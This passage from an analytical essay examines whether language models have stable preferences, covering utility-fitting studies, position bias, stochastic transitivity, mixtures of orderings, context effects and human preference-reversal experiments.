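About 80 per cent of randomly chosen pairs contain outcomes from different groups. The fitted utilities would get all of those right and half of the others, for an accuracy of about 90 per cent. A cycle could arise only when all three outcomes came from the same group, which happens 4 per cent of the time. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of those cases, so the overall cycle rate would be about 1 per cent. A model with only five levels of preference would therefore score much like GPT-4o on both measures,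 if the held-out pairs were a random sample.

This imaginary model does have one utility function plus noise, so it is not a counterexample, but it does limit what the headline figures can support. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates, and report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. That rate depends on fine differences between outcomes that a five-level function would treat as equal. Mazeika and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their fitted utilities usually followed a smooth logarithmic curve as the number of lives or other goods increased, and coin tosses would not produce such a curve.

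The utilities' incorrect predictions for some pairs need not be due to noise either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a test that rejects the hypothesis of a single ordering with the same noise on every option.

Beliefs can distort the scale too. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model which believes a cure for cancer already exists may give low utility to news of its discovery. Another model that cares just as much about cancer patients, but doesn't have that belief, could rank the news near the top. The fitted utilities would then make a difference in information look like a difference in values.

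### Answers that flip with the order

When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues count this as ten choices of the money and ten of the car, so the fitted model treats the pair as a tie. At 10,000 dollars GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and at 1,000 dollars it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is a learned way of expressing indifference when a question forces a choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B".

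The main evidence is that averaging over the two orders of the options made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better in a wide range of models. This shows that the lean towards an option's letter carries little information about the outcomes, so removing it helps to recover how the model ranks them. But averaging would improve predictions in the same way if the lean were a format error unrelated to indifference.

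The car example fits at least three explanations. GPT-4o may value the car at almost exactly 3,000 dollars. It may slightly prefer one of the two but lean towards "A" strongly enough to hide that preference. Or it may have no ranking of cars against middling sums of money, like the person who cannot rank the pyramids against the panda. Averaging gives 50 per cent, or close to it, in all three cases.

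Finer price steps would help to separate these explanations. If 3,000 dollars is a true tie, the model should start to favour the money at 3,100. If it still answers "A" in both orders at 2,000 and at 6,000 dollars, a precise tie is no longer plausible. In that case, a hidden preference should still shift the answer probabilities steadily towards the money as the price rises, even while "A" remains the more likely answer, whereas a model with no ranking might show no shift until the price became extreme. The three prices that Mazeika and colleagues report are too far apart to settle the question.

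### Can logits be utilities?

Buchanan and Foster propose a more direct way to measure a model's utilities, based on their proof that sampling the next word is a form of random utility model. The model's scores for the candidate words are called *logits*, and the *softmax* rule turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where u_i is the logit of candidate i and τ is the temperature. Sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding an independent random number, scaled by τ, to each logit and picking the highest total. The random numbers must follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes extreme values.

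The proof is easiest to follow as a race in which candidate i finishes at time exp(−(u_i/τ + ε_i)), where ε_i is its Gumbel noise. The candidate with the highest noisy score finishes first. Candidate i's time follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(u_i/τ), and its chance of finishing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

Economists have used this model of choice since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, but with human subjects they have to infer the utilities from the choices and assume a distribution for the noise. With an open-weight language model, they can read the logits directly and set the noise themselves, which would be an advantage if the logits were utilities.

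The equivalence cannot show that the scores are utilities, since it holds for any scores, including the reward scores in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026). Suppose a model is asked whether the capital of Australia is (A) Canberra or (B) Sydney, and the logit for A is 3 higher. At a temperature of 1, it will answer "A" about 95 per cent of the time, and under the theorem A's "utility" will be 3 points above B's. But the gap reflects how strongly the model favours Canberra as the correct answer, and nobody would conclude that it likes Canberra more.

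Buchanan and Foster accept that the softmax rule does not guarantee stable preferences. Within a single prompt the logits are just numbers, and numbers cannot form a cycle, so a model passes any test of transitivity automatically. The test has content only when the three comparisons come from separate prompts. For one utility function to lie behind them all, the logits must satisfy

u_i(x) = κV_i + ζ(x),

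where x is the prompt, V_i is the value of the option that label i stands for, κ is a fixed scale, and ζ(x) is a constant that affects every label equally. Changing the wording or swapping the options may then change ζ but not the gap between two options' logits.

The random numbers in the theorem come only from sampling, so they explain why a model gives different answers to the same prompt, but not why its favourite changes when the options swap places. That change comes from the logits, which are fixed for a given prompt. What Mazeika and colleagues call noise includes both kinds of variation, and the second kind may not be random.

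### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested whether the logit gaps stay fixed in twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering. Each model chose between two investment portfolios and could reply only with a label. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, from 2 to 18 per cent, and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, from 10 to 55 per cent. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the seven open-weight models and, for most of the other five, estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

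They showed every pair in both orders and corrected for position with the formula

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu_mirror),

where Δu is the logit of A minus the logit of B, and Δu_mirror is the same difference after the portfolios swap places. Suppose the model values portfolio x 1 point above portfolio y, but label A gets 3 extra points wherever it appears. With x as A, the gap is 1 + 3 = 4. With y as A, it is −1 + 3 = 2. Half the difference is 1, the true gap.

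The model picks x 98 per cent of the time in one order and 12 per cent in the other, so averaging the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues do, gives 55 per cent. Without the lean, the model would pick x 73 per cent of the time. Averaging keeps x ahead but makes a clear preference look like a near tie, so it can hide a preference as well as the lack of one. The logit correction avoids this, provided the lean is equally strong in both orders.

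The table gives four of the results. A score of 1 is perfect in the first three columns of figures.

| Model | Even split between identical portfolios | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
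| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

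Every model always favoured the dominant portfolio, and its choices were largely transitive. When a model's first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, the transitivity score is how often the third choice agrees, in this case A over C. Choosing at random would score 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, and its third choice contradicted the first two in one case in seven.

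These results are much stronger evidence than the softmax theorem, because a model could have failed both tests. They support a fairly stable ordering of portfolios, but they do not show what the model is ranking the portfolios by. A model asked which of two cities has more people could also give perfectly transitive answers, because it would be ranking the cities by population. A model might likewise rank portfolios by how often financial advisers recommend them. That would still be a preference in the thin sense, but the tests would not justify calling it the model's own attitude to risk.

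### When a useless option changes the odds

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. It is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries. Buchanan and Foster tested it by adding a portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. No model came close to a perfect score. A score of 0.122, like Gemma 4's, corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. If the odds had been 4 to 1 for one portfolio, they might now be 60 to 1 for it, or nearly 4 to 1 for the other. The score measures the size of the change but not whether the more likely choice changed.

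An economist who saw this in people could suppose that the noise on similar options is correlated. That can't explain it in a language model, because softmax sampling is equivalent to adding independent noise to each label's logit, so the gap between the logits must have changed.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both this failure and the uneven split between identical portfolios, but their scores offer little support for that. Across the twelve models, the two sets of scores have a correlation of only about 0.24, and Gemma 2 does well on one but badly on the other.

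The scores can also mislead, because they depend on how strongly a model's logits respond to value. Buchanan and Foster estimate this scale, κ, at 1.48 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama has the best score in the table largely because all its preferences are weak. If we treat each average score as one typical case and divide the change in log-odds by κ, the useless portfolio shifted Gemma 4's valuation by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return and Llama's by about 4.2.

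A training experiment shows that a model can fail this test and still follow one utility function when it compares pairs. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if it had a risk aversion of either 0.0001 or 0.0045. On new pairs, their method recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. An earlier version of the training, which didn't penalize position and menu effects, hit the two targets about as well, but those models scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on independence. Adding the penalties raised the scores to 0.948 and 0.800, so such failures are not inevitable in language models.

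### A stable ordering with unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster respond to these failures by arguing that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their intensity is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. They presented the options in both orders and measured how often a model chose the same position each time, so that position alone settled the answer. The seven open-weight models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other. They did it in 14 per cent of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the fitted utilities were about equal.

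The pattern supports their answer, but 14 per cent is not negligible. Everyone who wants high returns and low risk rejects dominated portfolios, so individual attitudes to risk show up only in the trade-offs. The paper's main text understates the problem by calling position bias harmless on the grounds that it appears only with identical portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster had four of the small models explain their reasoning before choosing, the average lean grew stronger in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched sides.

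Rewording the question is a harder test of the claim that the ordering is stable. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β. Consider a safer portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20, and a riskier one with 12 and 35. The function favours the safer portfolio if β is above 0.0064, so it predicts that Gemma 2 will choose the safer one and Gemma 4 the riskier.

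With the original wording, Ministral 3 had the highest β of all, 0.0114. With the same information in a compact layout, its β fell to 0.0043, and the fitted function switched from the safer portfolio to the riskier one. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings that Buchanan and Foster tried.

Defenders of the single-utility view could reply that Ministral was already close to indifferent. At a temperature of 1, and with no lean towards either label, the fitted function predicts that Ministral chooses the safer portfolio 61 per cent of the time under the original wording and the riskier one 56 per cent of the time under the compact layout. But at a temperature of zero, where the model always gives its most probable answer, the same change would switch it from always choosing the safer portfolio to always choosing the riskier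 one. A model whose logits respond weakly to value is near indifference for almost every trade-off, so for Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B the exception for near-indifference covers most of the choices that could reveal an attitude to risk. The single-utility view fits Gemma 4's choices between two portfolios much better, even though Gemma 4 has the worst score in the table when a third portfolio is added.

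## The view that a model has several orderings, or a different one in each context

A model whose choices form a cycle may have several consistent orderings and use different ones for different answers. Majority voting can produce a cycle in a similar way. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Ramon Llull described the problem in the thirteenth century, and the Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it.

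A language model could resemble this small electorate in two ways. It could pick one of the three rankings at random each time it answers, so that it chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A equally often. Chawla, Thompson and Young argue for this kind of random variation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Or the model could use one ranking when it writes a news article, another for a Reddit post and a third for a school essay, as Trhlik and colleagues argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. The cycle would then appear only when a researcher pools answers from different contexts.

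### Strong stochastic transitivity

Counting cycles is a blunt test, because a model's choices can fit a single noisy ordering badly without forming any cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that it choose A over C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least 80 per cent. In general, if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half, then

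P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)).

This follows if every option has a fixed value and the same amount of noise, because the chance of choosing one option over another then depends only on the gap between their values. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so it is at least as large as either.

Chawla and colleagues tested the condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In two tasks with right answers, the models judged which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two tasks, they judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had presented them to the public. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs.

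The experiment controlled for format errors by showing every pair in both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels, and by using four prompts for each task. The prompts differed in wording and in whether they gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

For each set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the condition. If the model in the example chose A over C only 65 per cent of the time, the shortfall would be 15 percentage points. Some shortfall will always appear by chance, so they simulated answers from a single ordering with equal noise and compared the averages. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task, and it was still larger when they analysed each prompt and each order separately.

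The excess was often small. It averaged about 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine, and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. But a small average can still include clear contradictions. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

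### How many orderings?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five orderings to the choices. In a mixture, each comparison begins with a random draw, which selects ordering k with probability π_k. The probability of choosing item i over item j is then

P_k(i over j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)·σ(θ_ik − θ_jk),

where α_k is the chance that the model simply tosses a coin, θ_ik is the value of item i in ordering k, and σ is the logistic function.

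The effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), takes account of how common each one is. Two equally common orderings count as 2, but if one has 90 per cent of the weight, the effective number is 1.38. In the table, an asterisk marks results where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
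| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Human answers to the Moral Machine, pooled from many people, had an effective number of 2.57 orderings. The most common ordering, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering was similar to the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's orderings were harder to interpret, and one of them favoured saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. It is easier to believe that a model has plural values when each of its orderings makes sense as a set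 of values.

The highest numbers in the table, DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 and OLMo's 4.86, are the least reliable. Both are close to the maximum, because the fit allowed at most five orderings. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four known orderings well but did worse with five.

If the extra orderings are real, they should help predict choices that were not used in the fit. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, and the mixture usually predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and cities, even though most models have more than one effective ordering in those two domains.

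### One ordering with uneven noise

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single ordering only if the noise is the same for every option. Chawla and colleagues count Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model among the models they have ruled out, but that model gives each option its own amount of noise. When the noise is unequal, a single ordering can violate the condition badly.

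Suppose options A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and spreads of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The Thurstonian formula gives

P(A over B) = Φ(0.5/√(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.57,

P(B over C) = Φ(0.5/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.9998,

P(A over C) = Φ(1/√(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.63.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 0.9998, and it falls 37 percentage points short. Yet the model has one utility function, and the ordering A, B, C correctly predicts the more common choice in every pair.

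The condition fails because A's utility varies so widely that it is usually either above both others or below both. About 57 per cent of draws produce the order A, B, C, about 37 per cent produce B, C, A, and the rest produce B, A, C. A researcher who fitted a mixture to these choices might well report two main orderings that differ only in where they put A. From the percentages alone, the researcher couldn't tell whether there are two orderings or a single one in which A's value is very uncertain.

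DeepSeek-R1 may have had a similar problem with Denver, the 19th largest US city. Denver came third in two of the fitted orderings, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, but 41st in the most common ordering. Of the sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8 per cent violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7 per cent overall. DeepSeek-R1 could have several rankings of American cities, or one ranking and a very unstable estimate of Denver's size.

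The fitted mixtures also show that violations can occur without several orderings, so something other than a mixture must explain at least some of them. The mixture fitted to OLMo 3 7B's choices between half-lives had only one effective ordering, but the model's excess shortfall there was 7.7 percentage points. This was about three times the excess shortfall of GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine, where the effective number of orderings was 3.86.

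Uneven noise also has limits as an explanation. If the noise is normally distributed, the option with the higher average utility wins more than half of its comparisons with any lower one, so a true majority cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman would be impossible. But 50 items form 19,600 sets of three, and near-ties can look like cycles by chance, so a single apparent cycle is weak evidence of a true one. A fairer test would count all the majority cycles and compare the total with what a single ordering with uneven noise would produce.

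### Several orderings of the facts

Isotopes have only one correct ordering by half-life, yet Qwen 2.5 14B had an effective number of 4.48 on this task and DeepSeek-R1 had 4.08. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items, but they attribute several orderings on value-laden tasks to plural values. The statistical method does not distinguish between these causes. The only reason to interpret the results differently is that half-lives have a right answer and moral dilemmas may not.

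Confusion could also affect the value-laden tasks. A model that only sometimes gets a pun will rank the joke high in some answers and low in others without having two senses of humour. Asking the model to explain each joke could help distinguish confusion from plural tastes. If its explanations are poor for the jokes whose rankings vary, confusion is the more likely cause. If it explains those jokes well, and one ordering favours wordplay while another favours dark humour, the case for plural tastes is stronger.

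A single ordering doesn't show that a model has the relevant knowledge either. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3 7B each had one effective ordering of half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with too little knowledge end up with a single uninformative ranking.

### Choices that no mixture can produce

If enough orderings could explain any set of choices, the view that models have several would be empty. But any one ordering can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Averaging over any number of orderings therefore gives

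P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The three voters reach this limit, because each probability is two-thirds and the total is 2. A model that followed the cycle 90 per cent of the time in each pair would have a total of 2.7, which no mixture of consistent orderings can produce. A model that tossed a coin every time would have a total of 1.5, so a model can satisfy the condition without having any preferences.

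Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 for both weak stochastic transitivity and this condition. The models made 60,000 choices between gambles from earlier experiments with people, such as a 7 in 24 chance of 5 dollars or an 8 in 24 chance of 4.75 dollars. Song and colleagues found only 11 cases of substantial evidence for a violation, all in versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. However, they pooled the choices from the two presentation orders, so a model that always took the first gamble would look like one that chose at random, and would pass.

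Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examined what pooling can hide. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers directly, with reasoning switched off.

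In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking matched the majority choice in every pair. A mixture of rankings could account for only 13 sets, although the test allowed any combination of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles. A single ranking can pass where a mixture fails because the single-ranking test uses only the majority choice in each pair. Suppose a model always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but chooses X over Z only half the time. No majority choice contradicts the ranking X, Y, Z. But every ranking in a mixture would have to put X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z, so the model would choose X over Z every time.

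This is evidence against random variation between orderings as a general account, because the mixtures Chawla and colleagues fitted are special cases of those Wasson and colleagues tested. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ordering and still fit them poorly. But the two experiments used different models and questions, and a pass-or-fail test counts even near misses as failures. For example, if the probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97, the choices fail the mixture's condition by only 0.01.

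When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, even though it had failed that test in all 12 sets. Averaging can hide even a perfect cycle. If a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in one set, and always makes the opposite choices in another, each pair averages 50 per cent.

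Much of the instability came from presentation order. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, it moved physical harm from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second-least bad. The order of two sentences carries no moral information, so a bias towards one position explains such a reversal better than plural values do.

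### The same questions in five settings

It is easier to test whether preferences depend on context, because researchers can choose the context. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or in response to a neutral prompt. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

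One experiment fitted a separate Thurstonian model in each setting to 50 outcomes similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues, including sums of money, lives saved in different regions and a nuclear war. The broad order of the categories stayed similar across settings, and the rank correlation between settings averaged 0.96. The order within categories was less stable, and 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Rankings were most stable for world events and least stable for animal welfare.

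Some of these changes matter for judgements about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. When it wrote a video script, it did so for two regions. In the other settings, it did so for none.

The exchange rates between outcomes also varied across the five settings. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, so an outcome worth twice as much as another in one setting could be worth nearly five times as much in a different one. The value of a human life in money varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

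The figure of 2.47 compares the most extreme settings for each pair of outcomes. The typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55. Sampling error also contributes to these differences, because five estimates of the same ratio would differ somewhat even if context had no effect. For 5 per cent of pairs, the ratio changed by a factor of 38 or more on average across the models, but changes this large can arise from dividing by a utility close to zero. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every ratio with that utility as its denominator doubles.

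In the other experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were more factual (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). Trhlik and colleagues measured how far each model ranked Global North countries above Global South ones. This gap varied across settings by an average of 1.9 places on the matters of taste but only 0.4 on the more factual traits.

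The contrast is weaker in tests of the individual choices, where answers differed significantly between settings in 40 per cent of cases for matters of taste and 31 per cent for factual traits. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the pattern was reversed, with significant differences in 14 of 20 factual tests and 19 of 40 tests of taste. A significant difference may be small, but life expectancy does not depend on what the model is writing, so a model that changes its answer about which of two countries has the higher life expectancy has given at least one wrong answer.

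The setting mattered much more than the wording. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting produced significant differences in 37 per cent of tests, while rewording the same setting did so in 10 per cent and changing the temperature in 5 per cent. Rewording also preserved the pattern across settings. On matters of taste, the gaps in favour of the Global North were 2.68 places with the neutral prompt and 0.67 in the video script. After rewording, they were 2.41 and 1.00. This is good evidence that the model's choices depend systematically on the setting.

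Reasoning appears to enlarge some of these effects. When Qwen3-30B had to answer immediately, the median shift in its exchange rates fell from 2.33 to 1.36. The results for Llama 3.3 70B on countries were more mixed. Without reasoning, the gap between North and South varied less across settings, but the number of significant differences rose from 22 to 41 out of 60.

### When a setting should change the answer

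People also choose differently in different settings, often with good reason. A teacher may recommend one novel for the beach and another for a university course. Her recommendations are consistent, because the first is meant to provide a relaxing afternoon and the second a useful seminar. A different answer is reasonable when the new setting changes the consequences or purpose of the choice.

An irrelevant frame changes neither the consequences of a choice nor its purpose. Wasson and colleagues varied both relevant and irrelevant features. A model could reasonably judge disloyalty worse than unfairness when the disloyalty is serious and the unfairness trivial, and change that judgment when the severity changes. Moving the disloyal act to second place in the prompt would not justify such a change.

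The writing tasks that Trhlik and colleagues used are harder to classify. "Cooler people" may mean something different in a video blog than in a school essay, and a writer has good reason to think about the audience. But preventing a death in South Asia is the same event whatever the model is writing. If Claude is choosing which event should happen, the change in its ranking is inconsistent because the setting is irrelevant. If it is instead choosing which event the essay should favour, it may be guessing what a teacher expects.

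Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what users expect. If only the guesses changed, a model could have one stable preference for giving users suitable text. The fitted utilities would then describe what the model thinks belongs in each kind of text, and would be weak evidence of which outcomes the model would bring about if it could.

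Two changes to the prompt could help tell these cases apart. An experimenter could keep the setting but state that the choice decides what happens, not what the text will argue. If the differences between settings disappear, the models were probably choosing what to write. The experimenter could also replace the setting with the feature that supposedly matters, such as an audience of teenagers. If the same preference returns, the model is responding to that feature, and we can ask whether the feature is a good reason for the preference. If only the word "Reddit" produces the effect, the model may just be reproducing a pattern learned from Reddit posts.

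The context view also needs a rule for what counts as a context. If a researcher can invent a new context for every contradictory answer, the view can fit any behaviour, just as an account that allows unlimited performance errors can. The researcher should therefore define the contexts in advance and test the orderings on new prompts. An ordering fitted to some of a model's Reddit posts should predict its choices in others that differ in topic and wording.

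## The view that the question creates the preference

On the view that a model has several orderings, those orderings still exist before anyone asks about them. A more radical view is that people and models often have no preference to report and work one out while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic introduces this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with an exchange between three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The case for the third umpire's view began with experiments on how people bet.

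### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

One bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. A second, riskier bet gives a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars. Their expected values are almost the same, at 3.95 and 3.94 dollars.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose between the bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the six pairs the paper reports in detail, the students chose the safer bet 51 per cent of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88 per cent of the time. When they chose the safer bet, they later priced the long shot higher 83 per cent of the time.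 This pattern is called a *preference reversal*. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare.

The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Their ratings were as high when they reversed (3.10) as when they chose the safer bet and also priced it higher (3.06), so they were not indifferent. The effect also persisted in a smaller experiment with careful instructions and real money, where 11 of 14 students reversed at least once.

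Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then ran the test in a Las Vegas casino with 44 people, seven of them professional dealers, who played for money. Players chose the safer bet 229 times and priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or 81 per cent. They might have asked high prices for long shots as a bargaining tactic, or because they enjoyed playing them, so the game also included mirror-image bets that players could expect to lose. Either motive should have worked against a reversal on these bets. Yet in 76 per cent of the cases where players chose the bet with the larger possible loss, they put a worse price on it than on the bet they had rejected.

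### Why prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people use different calculations to answer the two questions. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. The safer bet's 4 dollars needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot's 16 dollars has to fall by three-quarters to reach the bet's expected value, and people stop too soon. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged 3.56 dollars above expected value, while those for safer bets averaged 7 cents below it. One student in the later experiment defended a price by saying it was less than half the prize. His chance of winning was only 7 in 36, and he admitted he had not been thinking about the odds.

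A choice has no such starting point, and people who choose give more weight to the probabilities. Slovic and his colleagues later turned this into the *compatibility hypothesis*, which says that a feature of an option counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. The hypothesis predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money, and the rate did fall from 41 to 24 per cent with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

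This view also predicts preference reversals without gambling. In one experiment that Slovic describes, people compared a payment of 1,600 dollars in a year and a half with one of 2,500 dollars in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time but put a higher cash value on the later one 75 per cent of the time. These options involve no stated probabilities, so misread probabilities can't be the whole explanation for reversals.

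Asking people to choose can also distort their answers. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people look for a reason when they choose, and that saving lives is an easy reason to defend.

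Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman added a sure amount between the two prices to find out where reversals come from. Someone might choose the safer bet but price it at 4 dollars and the long shot at 7. The experimenter then offers a choice between 5 dollars and each bet. If the person takes the 5 dollars over the long shot, their price of 7 is too high, judged by their own choices. If they prefer the long shot to 5 dollars, and 5 dollars to the safer bet, their three choices form a cycle.

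Only 10 per cent of the reversals involved a cycle, and most came from people overpricing the long shot. People's choices were therefore largely consistent with one another but conflicted with the prices they gave. The same could be true of a language model. Mazeika and colleagues found low cycle rates, but they measured these by comparing choices only with other choices, so the rates cannot rule out reversals between choices and prices.

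### Is there anything for the errors to hide?

In 1972, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that the effort of combining different kinds of information can push people into shortcuts that do an injustice to their "underlying system of values". This claim distinguishes competence from performance, because it assumes that the values exist and that the shortcuts keep people's choices from reflecting them. By 1995, Slovic interpreted the same experiments differently and doubted that people have such a system for complex or unfamiliar choices.

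He compares preference with weight. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and a sliding scale weighs them one at a time. The agreement between the two methods, called *procedure invariance*, is part of why we think objects have weights. Choosing is like using the pan balance and pricing is like using the sliding scale, but choices and prices often disagree. Calling the long shot "overpriced" only describes the direction of the disagreement and does not make the choice correct and the price wrong.

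The test for a corrected preference can help distinguish the two interpretations. If people have an underlying value, different kinds of help with pricing should all lead them to the same answer, whereas the answers may differ if people construct the value. Some economists eliminated reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But this alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, since penalties could teach people to be consistent without revealing what they had wanted all along.

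### Four language models price the bets

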